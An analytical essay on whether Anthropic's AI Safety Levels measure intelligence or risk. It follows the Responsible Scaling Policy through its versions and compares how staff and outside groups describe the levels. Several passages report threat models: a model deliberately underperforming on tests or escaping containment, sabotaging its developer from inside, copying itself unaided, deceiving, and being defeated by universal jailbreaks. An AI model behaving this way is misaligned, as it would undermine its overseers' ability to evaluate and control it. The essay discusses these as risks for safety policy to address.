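Anthropic introduced the levels as "a series of AI capability thresholds that represent increasing potential risks". A reader who stops at "thresholds" will take this for a scale of capability, but the rest of the phrase shows that the levels are ordered by potential risk. AI researchers use "capability" for both a particular skill and a system's overall ability, which adds to the confusion. In the summary table, Anthropic used it for particular skills, under the heading "Dangerous Capabilities".

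The footnote defining scaling as increasing "capabilities and intelligence" matters because Anthropic used the term in its central promise, which was to pause scaling whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for the corresponding ASL. Under this definition, Anthropic promised to stop making its systems more intelligent until it had the safeguards for the corresponding ASL. Safeguards and intelligence would then be expected to rise together, but the promise doesn't require each degree of intelligence to have its own ASL, even though its wording can give that impression.

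Anthropic also wrote that it intended ASL-3 to characterise a model's "underlying knowledge and abilities". In context, "underlying" only means that trained refusals don't lower the level, and the abilities that count are the dangerous ones in the ASL-3 definition. The phrase partly supports reading the levels as levels of intelligence, since it makes the level depend on what the model can do.

A less familiar passage gives better support for reading the levels as levels of intelligence. To illustrate the danger of merely possessing a model, Anthropic gave the example of one whose "general capabilities" would help a thief make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic named general ability as a source of danger here, but only as an example, and didn't claim it was the only source. It also expected that models at higher levels would probably have increasingly powerful beneficial uses, which makes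 most sense if useful and dangerous abilities tend to grow together.

Anthropic also used general ability to help decide when to test models for dangerous skills. It tied its testing schedule to effective compute, which it planned to track with measures such as how accurately a model predicts text it has not seen before, about as general a measure as exists for a language model. A model whose effective compute had grown fourfold would still have stayed at the same AI Safety Level if it showed no dangerous skills.

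### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: separate names for abilities and safeguards

Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, redefined "ASL" to refer to groups of technical and operational safeguards. The term "previously also referred to models", according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025, version 2.1). Anthropic said it wanted to match safeguards to specific capabilities "rather than broad model categories". The phrase "an ASL-3 model", official shorthand for about thirteen months, no longer fitted the definition.

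Anthropic filled the gap with two new terms. A *capability threshold* is an ability, specified in advance, that makes the existing safeguards inadequate once a model has it. The *required safeguards* are the protections the company must then put in place. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into ASL Standards, each made up of a Deployment Standard for the use of a model and a Security Standard for protecting it from theft. With these terms, Anthropic could describe a model's abilities without giving the model an ASL.

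The same revision shows how much the level depended on Anthropic's judgement about danger. Under version 1.0, a model that passed the autonomy test triggered the procedure for ASL-3. In version 2.0, Anthropic downgraded the abilities behind that test to a "checkpoint", having concluded that they did not call for ASL-3 at the levels it first considered. A model that reached the checkpoint would get further tests, and staff would speed up their work on stronger safeguards, but the model would no longer move to ASL-3 automatically. The same model, with these skills and no other dangerous ones, could have needed ASL-3 safeguards in September 2024 and only ASL-2 safeguards in November, even though its abilities were unchanged.

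By March 2025, the thresholds had labels combining a domain with a digit. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI R&D for research and development on AI itself.

| Threshold in version 2.1 | Ability, in brief | What Anthropic required |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | ASL-3 Deployment Standard and ASL-3 Security Standard |
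| CBRN-4 | Substantially boosting the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Probably both ASL-4 Standards, with details to follow |
| AI R&D-4 | Doing the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 Security Standard, plus a written case that the risks from a model with the wrong goals are acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speeding up AI progress | At least the ASL-4 Security Standard, plus a similar written case |
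| Cyber operations (no digit) | Greatly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Continuing assessment, with no fixed threshold |

One model can therefore reach the threshold in one domain but not in another. Suppose a model knows enough about pathogens to reach CBRN-3 but is too bad at running experiments on other AI systems to reach AI R&D-4. It needs ASL-3 safeguards for both deployment and security. Now suppose another model can do a junior AI researcher's job, so it has reached AI R&D-4, but it gives weapon-makers too little help to reach CBRN-3 because its developers removed most of the relevant biology and chemistry from its training data. It needs ASL-3 security and the written case, but not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, so it could be at ASL-2 for deployment and ASL-3 for security.

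Anthropic allowed for such splits, noting that a threshold might not require it to upgrade both standards. This makes it unclear what "an ASL-3 model" would be. The pathogen expert qualifies for ASL-3 under both standards, while the junior researcher qualifies under only one, even though its threshold has the higher number and its job probably takes a wider range of skills.

People can still get a single number out of this system by taking the strictest requirement. For security, the rule amounts to

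required level = max(2, s₁, s₂, …),

where 2 is the default and each s is the level of security that one of the model's thresholds calls for. Both imaginary models come out at 3. So does a third model that has reached CBRN-3 and AI R&D-4 together, although it can do everything dangerous that the other two can. The single number leaves out which thresholds a model has reached and how many.

Within one domain, a higher digit in a threshold label means a more dangerous ability, as with CBRN-4 and CBRN-3. The digits can't be compared across domains. CBRN-3 calls for ASL-3, but AI R&D-4 also calls for ASL-3 security, and AI R&D-5 calls for at least ASL-4 security. Anyone who sees "AI R&D-4" on its own is likely to assume, wrongly, that it goes with ASL-4. The policy has no CBRN-1 or CBRN-2, and the AI research series starts at 4.

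Anthropic set no ASL threshold for cyberattack skills because it couldn't yet tell where one should go or what safeguards it should require. It also worried that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but thought researchers understood the problem too poorly to make commitments about it. A model could therefore improve greatly at cyberattacks or persuasion without automatically needing a higher ASL.

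In the changelog, Anthropic came close to rejecting a single scale. In March 2025 it dropped its 2023 promise to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below. Anthropic explained that the extra complexity wasn't worth it because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This remark is about dangerous abilities rather than intelligence, but it is a problem for the strong claim. If the ASLs were grades of general ability, one would expect dangerous abilities to appear in groups as models moved from one grade to the next.

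Parts of Anthropic's policy still encourage the intelligence reading. In the glossary to version 2.1, higher ASLs correspond to stronger measures "required for more capable models". One rule also uses overall progress as a proxy for danger. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic couldn't yet provide it, staff were not to train any other model of "comparable or greater capabilities", as measured by effective compute. They would in effect treat a model as dangerous because it was at least as advanced as one already known to be dangerous, which is a reasonable precaution only if danger and ability usually go together. By this time, though, Anthropic planned to measure effective compute on material relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science, so the measure was narrower than general ability.

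Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) followed on 14 May and kept the same labels. It made a small change, amending a footnote about which thieves the ASL-3 Security Standard had to stop. Anthropic had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Its reasons differed by domain, but in both it saw theft by insiders as a small part of the risk. At CBRN-3, it worried that many people would get access to an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. At AI R&D-4, it worried mostly that the model itself would sabotage the company from inside.

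The label "ASL-3" thus stood for slightly weaker security on 14 May than on 13 May. Such a change is ordinary for a safety standard but would be strange for a grade of intelligence.

### Version 3.0: thresholds without numbers

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains four thresholds, which have names but no digits:

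- Non-novel chemical or biological weapons production
- Novel chemical or biological weapons production
- High-stakes sabotage opportunities
- Automated research and development in key domains

For each one, Anthropic set out what it planned to do and what it thought the whole industry should do. It would not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It built those recommendations around strong arguments for safety "rather than AI Safety Levels".

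Anthropic kept the ASLs in a smaller role. In an appendix, it said it still used them to refer to "*present* levels of risk mitigations", meaning the safeguards around models it already had. For the first threshold, for example, it planned to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections", which include classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests and answers), special access for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, and security controls. For future models, it had found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and preferred to describe what a developer should have to argue and which attackers the argument should cover.

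In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level in advance, but it still planned to explain the ASL-4 Standards in a future update. In 2026, it stopped writing such standards for future models, so the policy never contained a full ASL-4 Standard. The claim that "ASL-4 means near-AGI" therefore refers to a level that Anthropic sketched, tied to a few thresholds and then stopped using for planning.

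The policy still used the number 4. Anthropic recommended that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for novel weapons and automated research. SL4 is a level on RAND's scale of protection against theft, but someone who remembers that ASL-4 was supposed to come next could easily confuse the two.

In the appendix, Anthropic said it moved away from numbered levels because they were rigid. It did not mention readers who confuse them with levels of intelligence, whereas WHO dropped its own numbers partly because people misread them. Both gained flexibility but lost some clarity. Anthropic acknowledged the drawback that one developer's idea of a good safety argument may be very different from another's.

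The new thresholds are also harder to read as grades of intelligence, because one of them depends on how people use a system. Anthropic changed the column heading to "Capability or usage threshold". A system reaches the sabotage threshold only if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and if it has a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and to deceive. The same model, with the same intelligence, might be over this threshold when it helps to train its own successor at an AI company and well under it when it answers questions about a museum's opening hours. This moved the policy closer to laboratory biosafety, where the right precautions depend on the procedure as well as the organism.

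Some of the old ambiguity remains. In the sentence about rigid lists, Anthropic wrote of safeguards for "*future* levels of AI capability" just after using "levels" for safeguards. General progress also still triggers a requirement. When Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis.

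### The 2026 revisions and the labels CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and none brought back numbered plans. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in April, mainly clarified the threshold for automated research. Version 3.2, later that month, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, more power over outside reviews. Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel weapons in version 3.3, in May. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, returned to the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic admitted had "proven difficult to operationalize". The appendix on ASLs has the same wording in version 3.4 as in version 3.0.

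Anthropic also calls the two chemical and biological thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. It uses these labels in other documents, such as the June 2026 system card (a technical report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, where CB-2 is the threshold for novel weapons. The labels don't appear in the threshold tables of versions 3.0, 3.1 or 3.4, so a reader looking up "CB-2" there has to match it by its description. The labels omit the R and N of "CBRN" because the new thresholds no longer cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

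CB-1 closely resembles the old CBRN-3. Both concern significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, though CB-1 also requires that the weapons have serious potential for catastrophic damage. The ability barely changed, but the number fell from 3 to 1 because Anthropic started counting from the first threshold it cared about. The new numbers don't match ASLs either, since CB-1 calls for ASL-3 protections. Someone who assumes they match will take CB-2 for something milder than ASL-3, which is the opposite of the earlier mistake.

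CB-2 has changed more. In February 2026, it covered AI that could significantly help groups such as a moderately resourced team with expert support to produce weapons that might do far more damage than COVID-19. Since the May revision, it has covered models that can stand in for scarce human expertise. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches the threshold if it makes that recruitment unnecessary for the entire project. The weapons now need only be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

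This wording compares a model's performance on one kind of project with that of some of the most expert people in the world. The comparison gives some support to reading the levels as levels of intelligence, but a model could meet the standard and still be worse at accounting than an ordinary accountant.

The baseline has also changed, although its date has stayed roughly the same. Anthropic used search engines and textbooks in the first version, the online resources of 2023 in version 2.1, and, by version 3.4, what the team could do with only the best AI models of 2023.

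### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers have mostly avoided a single numbered scale in their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two tiers, High and Critical. A model at High could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a model at Critical could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI applies the tiers separately to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so a model can be High in one area and below High in another. OpenAI keeps its five-step scale of progress toward AGI separate from these tiers.

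Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels as the points at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. These levels also apply to particular domains, such as cyberattacks or machine learning research, and some are numbered within their domain. OpenAI calls its upper tier "Critical", while Google DeepMind uses the word in the name of all its thresholds, so it may not mean the same thing in the two companies' announcements.

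Neither company defines these tiers by reference to AGI, and the definitions contain no warning against reading them that way. A warning is probably less necessary here than in Anthropic's definitions, since few people would take "High in cybersecurity" to mean a step toward AGI. Confusion is most likely over AI self-improvement, because OpenAI's 2025 framework treats an AI agent that works as a superhuman research scientist as one sign of the Critical tier.

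### Passages that discourage or encourage the intelligence reading

Some wording encourages people to read Anthropic's levels as levels of intelligence, but it mostly supports the weak claim, since it links stronger safeguards to more capable models. The strong claim conflicts with the definitions in every version of the policy, and the conflict grows from version 2.0 on.

| Version | Passage, quoted or in brief | Effect | Reason |
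|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | "ASL-N" refers primarily to safety measures | Discourages | The number names something the company does |
| 1.0 | People may call a model "an ASL-3 model" | Encourages | The number sounds like a trait of the model |
| 1.0 | The levels are "AI capability thresholds" | Encourages | "Capability" can mean overall ability, although the sentence goes on to mention risk |
| 1.0 | Scaling increases "capabilities and intelligence" | Encourages | Anthropic links the growth of intelligence to the need for higher levels |
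| 1.0 | ASL-3 reflects "underlying knowledge and abilities" | Encourages | The level depends on what the model can do, although only dangerous abilities count |
| 1.0 | An ASL-4 system beats the best humans in some key areas, but not across the board | Both | It compares AI with people but denies that the AI is better at everything |
| 2.0 | "ASL" no longer refers to models | Discourages | A set of safeguards has no intelligence to rank |
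| 2.1 | Higher ASLs are for "more capable models" | Encourages | It suggests that a higher level goes with greater ability |
| 2.1 | Labels such as CBRN-3 and AI R&D-4 | Both | They separate the domains, but the digits look like steps on one ladder |
| 2.1 | Thresholds don't fall naturally into discrete levels | Discourages | Dangerous abilities need not arrive together |
| 3.0 | A threshold may depend on usage | Discourages | The same model can be above it in one job and below it in another |
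| 3.0 | Safeguards for "future levels of AI capability" | Encourages | "Levels" now seems to describe the AI |
| 3.4 | A model can replace world-leading weapons specialists | Both | It sets a very high human standard, but in one field |

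## How Anthropic's staff and outside groups have described the levels

In interviews, speeches and blog posts, Anthropic's staff have described the levels more loosely than the policy does, and have compared the upper levels with human experts more freely. Many people probably came across one of these descriptions before they saw the policy, if they ever saw it. Outsiders also defined a level that Anthropic had not yet defined.

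### The Future of Life Institute's own ASL-4

In October 2023, a month after Anthropic published its policy, the Future of Life Institute used the ASL labels to set out which AI systems should face which government regulations. Each level in its table has a capability trigger, which describes what a system can do or how much harm it could cause. From ASL-3 up, each level also has a hardware trigger, an amount of computation.

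| Level | Hardware trigger | Capability trigger | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | None | "Negligible potential for harm" | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | None | "Potential for minor harm" | The developer registers with a national authority | National authorities audit the system's safety |
| ASL-3 | 10²⁶ operations | "Potential for major harm" | A national authority approves a safety plan | National authorities approve an assessment that puts a limit on the risk of major harm |
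| ASL-4 | 10²⁷ operations | "AGI potential" | An international agency approves a safety plan | The agency certifies a formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |

The heading of the capability column marks levels 1 to 3 as "based on Anthropic's classification". The institute defined ASL-4 itself because Anthropic had not yet done so. The institute was open about this, but a reader who sees four ASL labels in the column can easily miss the note in the heading.

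The first three rows rank systems by harm, from negligible to minor to major. In the fourth row, the institute wrote "AGI potential" rather than a higher level of harm, such as "potential for catastrophe". It defined AGI as AI that can do all economically valuable cognitive tasks at the level of a human expert.

Even by this table, an ASL-4 system need not be an AGI. It qualifies if it has the potential to enable AGI, "alone or in combination with other available techniques". For example, suppose a language model could do every expert's job except that it forgot everything overnight, and engineers already had memory software that would fix this. The model would be at the institute's ASL-4 even before anyone connected it to that software.

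The institute also changed ASL-3. It added a way for "very capable foundation models", a category from the then-draft EU AI Act, to qualify. If the hardware trigger is enough by itself, as the word "trigger" suggests, any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would be at ASL-3 even if it had no dangerous skills. Anthropic used computing power only to help decide when to test a model. A regulator has a good reason to prefer the cruder rule, since a company can estimate how much computing power it will use before training, when there is no model to test. But computing power is a better guide to general ability than to any particular danger, so the institute's ASL-3 is already closer to a grade of intelligence than Anthropic's is.

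### Hostile states and models that copy themselves

Amodei discussed ASL-4 in *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, the 12 April 2024 episode of the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show. He introduced the levels as a ranking of danger, comparing them with biosafety levels, which he said classify "how dangerous a virus is" and therefore what people must do to contain it. Strictly, risk groups classify the danger, and biosafety levels set the containment measures.

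Klein pressed Amodei on what a model would have to do to reach each level. For ASL-3, Amodei said Anthropic was still refining its test, but he suggested that a model might qualify if it accounted for about 20% of the total risk of biological attacks, or if it increased that risk by 20%. (These differ slightly. If a model accounts for 20% of the total, the other 80% existed without it, so the model has increased the risk by 25%.) Either way, Anthropic would be estimating the risk of an attack, and the model's overall ability would matter only as far as it affected that risk.

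Amodei described ASL-4 in terms of both misuse and autonomy. On misuse, he worried about models that would greatly strengthen states such as North Korea, China or Russia in various military areas, which is much harder than helping a random person. On autonomy, he had in mind models close to being able to "replicate and survive in the wild". He put ASL-4 perhaps one step short of models that would raise truly existential questions. Earlier in the conversation, he had said ASL-4 would probably cover persuasion too, although Anthropic never set a threshold for persuasion.

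Amodei said that Anthropic had not yet fully specified ASL-4. He thought models could easily reach ASL-3 in 2024 or 2025, and ASL-4 "anywhere from 2025 to 2028". Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in May 2025, in line with his first guess. Many people in the industry expected AGI in the same years that he gave for ASL-4, so a listener may well conclude that ASL-4 means AGI.

Amodei probably did not mean that ASL-4 was "near-AGI", because he told Klein that he no longer thought of AGI as a single point. He had used the term a lot ten years earlier, when most researchers were building specialised systems such as cat detectors. He compared it to driving to Chicago, where the city's name is a useful destination from far away, but people talk about neighbourhoods and streets once they arrive. He thought AI systems were already very general, better than people in some ways and worse in others.

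He did expect both general ability and the dangers to keep rising with each generation of models. That forecast gives some support to the weak claim, though he says his only evidence for it is that such forecasts have been right for a few years.

The interview also contains a political reason for ranking models by danger. Amodei said it would be hard to persuade a military general or a company worth trillions of dollars to give up a huge advantage because an AI system might be dangerous one day. He thought people would be easier to persuade if someone could show that a particular model could help create biological weapons, since most people do not want such a technology in the world. A scale of intelligence would not serve this purpose, because generals and investors would probably want a model more if they learned it had reached a new grade of intelligence.

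### A speech to forecasters with both messages

Benjamin Mann, another Anthropic co-founder, spoke on 7 June 2024 at Manifest, a gathering of forecasters. In *Manifest Speech 2024* (Mann, 2024), he both rejected and encouraged the reading of AI Safety Levels as levels of intelligence, sometimes within a few sentences.

Mann began by saying that it felt as if the world was "on the cusp of artificial general intelligence". He then introduced the levels, explaining that the term ASL refers to "the safety standards themselves, not the capability categories". He added that staff might say "ASL-3 model", but only as informal shorthand. Mann made this distinction near the start of his talk, although the policy of the time gave it only in a footnote.

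In his next paragraph, he said the idea was to sort AI systems into levels "based on the capabilities they exhibit". After that, he mostly applied the level numbers to models. His descriptions of the first three levels follow the policy fairly closely and concern danger. He said Anthropic had not fully defined ASL-4, but that his listeners could imagine a model that automated key steps of research, or one that even a nation-state would find extremely costly to contain. He then said that "ASL-4 models exhibit expert human-level abilities across a wide-range of domains."

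That sentence is some of the best evidence for the middle claim, whether or not such a model would count as AGI. Mann describes, in the present tense and without hedging, models that nobody had built and a level that Anthropic had not defined. The ability Mann describes is also broader but less exceptional than in the 2023 policy, where Anthropic guessed that an ASL-4 system would beat the best humans in some key areas but not in every area.

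He thought ASL-5, which Anthropic had not defined either, would probably cover models that significantly surpass the most capable people and organisations. Such models could do research and pursue goals over several years, gathering resources as they went. He warned that they could cause an unprecedented catastrophe if their goals did not match human interests.

Mann wanted forecasters to use the levels as milestones. People could stop arguing about vague timelines, he suggested, and predict when models would reach ASL-3 or ASL-4. His main example shows why this is attractive and also why it needs care. Suppose models will have ASL-3 capabilities in two years, but the safeguards will take three years to build. A developer that follows the policy will then have to wait a year before it can release such a model. In general,

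delay = max(0, s − c),

where c is the time until a model needs the safeguards and s is the time until they are ready. Mann used "ASL-3" in talking about both times. The calculation works only if the forecaster keeps the abilities apart from the safeguards, and someone who took ASL-3 to be a grade of intelligence would estimate c and forget about s. Mann considered this a common mistake in another form. He thought more forecasts of AI progress should allow for the possibility that safety work falls behind and developers have to pause.

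Later examples blur the distinction. Mann said that "a clear definition of what ASL-4 entails" would help people estimate its likelihood, although he had already told them that Anthropic had not finished defining it. In one hypothetical, he imagined a 30% chance of an ASL-4 model within five years and a 70% chance that transformative AI would arrive more gradually over ten to fifteen years, and he suggested dividing money and effort between the two possibilities in proportion. This makes sense only if the ASL-4 model is the fast route to transformative AI, so here "ASL-4" does mean something like the arrival of very general and powerful AI.

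But Mann also described a future of uneven progress, in which people have very capable language models for a long time without the more advanced autonomous abilities. As a current example, he cited Anthropic's finding that Claude 3 was more capable than its predecessor but remained at the same level, below ASL-3. In one test, researchers who answered questions about dangerous biological and chemical agents with Claude 3's help did no better than others who used Google. Claude 3 had improved at hacking but failed the hardest tasks, and it solved parts of the tests for autonomous replication without reaching the 50% that would have raised serious concerns.

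Anthropic was not certain of the result. Mann put the odds at 30% that, with more training and better prompts, Claude 3 would have passed the company's tests for copying itself unaided. He gave the same odds that it would have reached one or more of the weapons thresholds.

Forecasters have reason to be wary of using the levels as milestones. A forecasting question needs an event that everyone can recognise, but Anthropic can change what counts as reaching ASL-3. It downgraded its original autonomy test four months after the speech, so someone who had correctly predicted in June when a model would pass that test could still have been wrong about when it would reach the level.

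### A plan that matches the levels to human ability

In *The Checklist* (3 September 2024), Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, matched the levels to general ability more explicitly than Mann had, but warned readers not to rely on the match. He set out what Anthropic, or another developer in its position, would have to accomplish for the arrival of superhuman AI to go well. He stressed that these were his own views and that most people at Anthropic would disagree with at least a few of the major points.

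Bowman preferred the term "transformative AI", or TAI, to AGI. He defined it roughly as AI that could serve as a "drop-in replacement for humans in all remote-work-friendly jobs", including research on AI itself. He divided the future into three chapters:

- Before TAI, the best models are at ASL-2, ASL-3 or perhaps "the early stages of ASL-4".
- When models start to qualify as TAI, they are "solidly at ASL-4".
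- When models are superhuman across the board, they call for ASL-5 precautions.

A reader who stopped here could reasonably conclude that ASL-4 means near-AGI, and that models might reach it only a little before they could replace every remote worker.

Bowman then explained that he was assuming risk and capability "track each other in a relatively predictable way". He wrote that "this is not guaranteed to be the case" because Anthropic defines the levels by how much protection a model warrants. He took his list of goals more seriously than the division into chapters.

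Bowman didn't explain how the two might diverge, but one of his goals suggests a way. He wanted developers to help society defend itself against AI, for instance by making power grids and other critical infrastructure harder to hack. Anthropic had acknowledged in 2023 that better defences could lower the level a model needs. Bowman also considered it an open question how much of the risk at ASL-3 and ASL-4 would come from misuse, how much from models with the wrong goals, and how much from indirect routes such as research with both peaceful and military uses. The answer matters for the middle claim because misuse might require only a narrow skill, whereas a model that pursued its own goals in the world would probably need a wider range of skills.

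Later in the post, Bowman is less cautious and refers to "early TAI (i.e., ASL-4)", as if the two were synonyms. A little later he describes ASL-4 more carefully as covering, "roughly speaking", near-human-level autonomy and direct misuse risks that could plausibly be catastrophic. The second part of this description concerns danger rather than how human-like the model is. People could quote the post for or against the intelligence reading, but Bowman considers whether the match is sound only in the paragraph with the warning, so that paragraph deserves more weight than the passing "i.e."

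Bowman's planning depended much less on his estimate of when a model would need ASL-4 protection than a casual reader might think. Anthropic would have to build that protection even if the estimate was wrong. He expected the security part to mean stopping all but the most sophisticated attacks by states, and he thought this was roughly the most the company could do without heavily interfering with its own research.

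### What Amodei meant by "any of these tasks"

Amodei went through all five levels on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024 (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). Anthropic had officially stopped using "ASL" for models the month before, in version 2.0 of its policy, but Amodei still called the models of the day ASL-2.

Amodei explained that these models were "simply not smart enough" to copy themselves unaided, or to give meaningful help with weapons beyond what people could find on Google. He was referring to two dangerous things the models could not do, although "smart" sounds like a judgement about general intelligence.

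At ASL-3, models would give real help to criminals, terrorists and others who do not work for a state. At ASL-4, models could strengthen a state that already had the relevant knowledge, or become the main source of the risk. They could also speed up AI research to some extent. At ASL-5, a model "could exceed humanity in their ability to do any of these tasks".

Amodei had been talking for several minutes about the abilities Anthropic tests its models for, so "these tasks" in the last phrase most likely refers to those. The tests covered help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the ability to act without supervision, which Anthropic had recently begun to measure through AI research. Cyberattacks also came up, but not writing novels, teaching children or diagnosing patients. Out of context, the phrase sounds like a definition of superintelligence.

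"Any" is also ambiguous. If it means "at least one", a model that exceeded humanity at designing pathogens would be at ASL-5 even if it could do little else. If it means "every one", the model would also have to exceed humanity at AI research. A system that was better than all human researchers at building AI could probably build another that was good at almost anything, so ASL-5 would then be hard to reach without something close to superintelligence, even though Amodei listed only dangerous tasks. He was speaking off the cuff and didn't make clear which meaning he intended.

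If the levels ranked intelligence, the recent progress Amodei described to Fridman should have shown up in them. He said models had gone from undergraduate level the year before to something like the level of a PhD student, though he admitted that people could quibble about which tasks he meant. On a set of real software engineering problems, the best score had risen from about 3% to about 50% in ten months. Yet Anthropic had placed Claude 2 at ASL-2 in September 2023, and its best model was still at ASL-2 when Amodei said this.

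Claude had also just learned to operate a computer by looking at screenshots and deciding where to click. This is a very general skill, useful for many kinds of office work. Amodei said it did not in itself increase the risk under Anthropic's policy, because it mostly let the model apply abilities it already had. He added that it might make a model scarier once the model had the cognitive capability for ASL-3 or ASL-4.

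Intelligence mattered more directly in one part of the interview. Amodei said that at ASL-3 the danger comes from people, so the safeguards are mainly security and filters on a few subjects. At ASL-4 the danger also comes from the model, which might be smart enough to do badly on Anthropic's tests on purpose or, in theory, to escape any containment its developers set up. Developers would then need to check its answers by other means, such as examining its internal workings.

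A more intelligent model is harder to test and contain, so intelligence is connected to the safeguards, which makes the weak claim more plausible. The step from ASL-3 to ASL-4 would still be a change in what developers had to guard against, and Amodei gave no measure of how intelligent a model has to be before that happens.

### Claude Opus 4 and the statements of 2025

Anthropic chose its words more carefully when it first had to apply ASL-3 protections, in May 2025. In its report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that the model "does not require" the protections of the ASL-4 Standard. It also wrote that it might "resume operating under ASL-2 protections" if the model turned out not to need ASL-3 protections. This wording nearly rules out reading the levels as levels of intelligence, though Anthropic doesn't mention that interpretation. A company can move a model from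 ASL-3 back to ASL-2 by changing the safeguards, without making the model less intelligent.

Other people kept using the shorthand. In 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused Anthropic of treating Claude Opus 4 as "an ASL-3 model" without keeping its promise to publicly define ASL-4. The post does not treat the levels as levels of intelligence. It quotes Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic co-founder, who explained the worry behind the new protections by describing a person trying to synthesise "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu".

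The complaint shows how the double meaning of "ASL-4" can cause confusion. Anthropic had announced that it had ruled out any need for the ASL-4 Standard, although it had not described the safeguards that standard would require. It could rule out the need because it had tested the model's abilities, and its policy described the next dangerous weapons ability, CBRN-4. Whether Anthropic had defined ASL-4 therefore depended on whether the term meant the abilities or the safeguards. The policy defined it as the safeguards, so the critic's version is more accurate, although Anthropic had formally dropped the promise two months earlier.

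According to *Benjamin Mann on Anthropic and AGI*, a summary on a reference site, Mann said in a 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast that ASL-3 meant a modest risk of harm, ASL-4 the potential for significant loss of life if people misuse a model, and ASL-5 the potential for extinction if a model has the wrong goals. If the summary is accurate, he was now ranking the levels by how many people might die, whereas in 2024 he had described ASL-4 models as having expert abilities in a wide range of domains.

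These descriptions are not very accurate either. The policy covers only catastrophes, so significant loss of life was already the concern at ASL-3. But misstating how much harm each level involves is a smaller mistake than taking the levels to measure intelligence.

Mann measured general ability separately, with what he called the economic Turing test. An employer takes on an agent for one or three months, and if the agent turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that job. According to the same summary, Mann considered "AGI" a loaded term and preferred to speak of transformative AI, which would arrive when machines could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. In *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, a transcript of the interview, the host asks how he would know that superintelligence had arrived. Without mentioning an ASL, Mann refers again to the economic Turing test and adds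 that if the world economy grew by more than 10% a year, compared with about 3% now, something really crazy must have happened.

The two measures could give very different results for the same system. An AI that could pass as a bookkeeper, a translator and an insurance clerk would be making good progress on the economic Turing test, but it might be no help to someone who wanted to start an epidemic.

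### The intelligence reading on outside sites

Some people outside Anthropic have nevertheless continued to read the levels as levels of intelligence. Dalrymple and colleagues' sentence about human and superhuman levels of intelligence dates from 2024, and later examples come from sites that summarise interviews. These scattered examples don't establish how common the mistake is.

One of them concerns the same 2025 interview in which Mann measured AGI by a different test. *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, a summary of the episode, says that the levels "assess the risk to society at different levels of model intelligence". It is unclear whether Mann or the summariser chose those words. They are right that Anthropic assesses risk, but they also suggest that it first grades models by intelligence and then works out how risky each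 grade is. Anthropic tests for specific dangerous skills without first grading models by intelligence.

*AI Safety Levels*, a page on the reference site that summarised Mann's interview, went further. In May 2026, its table gave the threshold for ASL-1 as "Below GPT-2" and for ASL-2 as "Basic capability; early GPT era". (GPT-2 was an OpenAI language model from 2019.) It described ASL-3 and above by their potential harm, from help with weapons of mass destruction up to extinction. The Future of Life Institute's table has the opposite pattern, with harm in the lower rows and AGI at the top.

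Defining the lower levels by model generation puts Claude 2 at the wrong level. Anthropic placed it at ASL-2 in 2023, long after the early GPT era.

A few paragraphs later, the same page gives a better account. It mentions the objection that levels based on capability are too crude, because a very capable model might have good goals and a less capable one bad goals. It then gives what it describes as Anthropic's view, that capability is a necessary but perhaps not a sufficient sign of risk. If that is right, a model at a high level must be capable of something dangerous, but a highly capable model can still belong at a low level, which contradicts the strong claim.

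## Whether a safety level can rank intelligence

The strong claim is that a model's safety level is itself a rank of general ability. Written as a formula, it is

L = f(g),

where L is the level, g is general ability, and f is a rule that turns one into the other and never gives a lower level for a higher g. Models of different ability may share a level, and most would have to, since there are so few levels.

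Safety levels can rank models by intelligence only if models can be put in order of general ability. This is debatable, because it is unclear how to compare a broad but mediocre system with a brilliant specialist. If models can't be ordered this way, there is no ranking for the levels to match. Even with a perfect test of general ability, a model's level would have to depend on that ability alone and never fall as it rises. One counterexample is enough to refute either condition.

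### Ordinal scales

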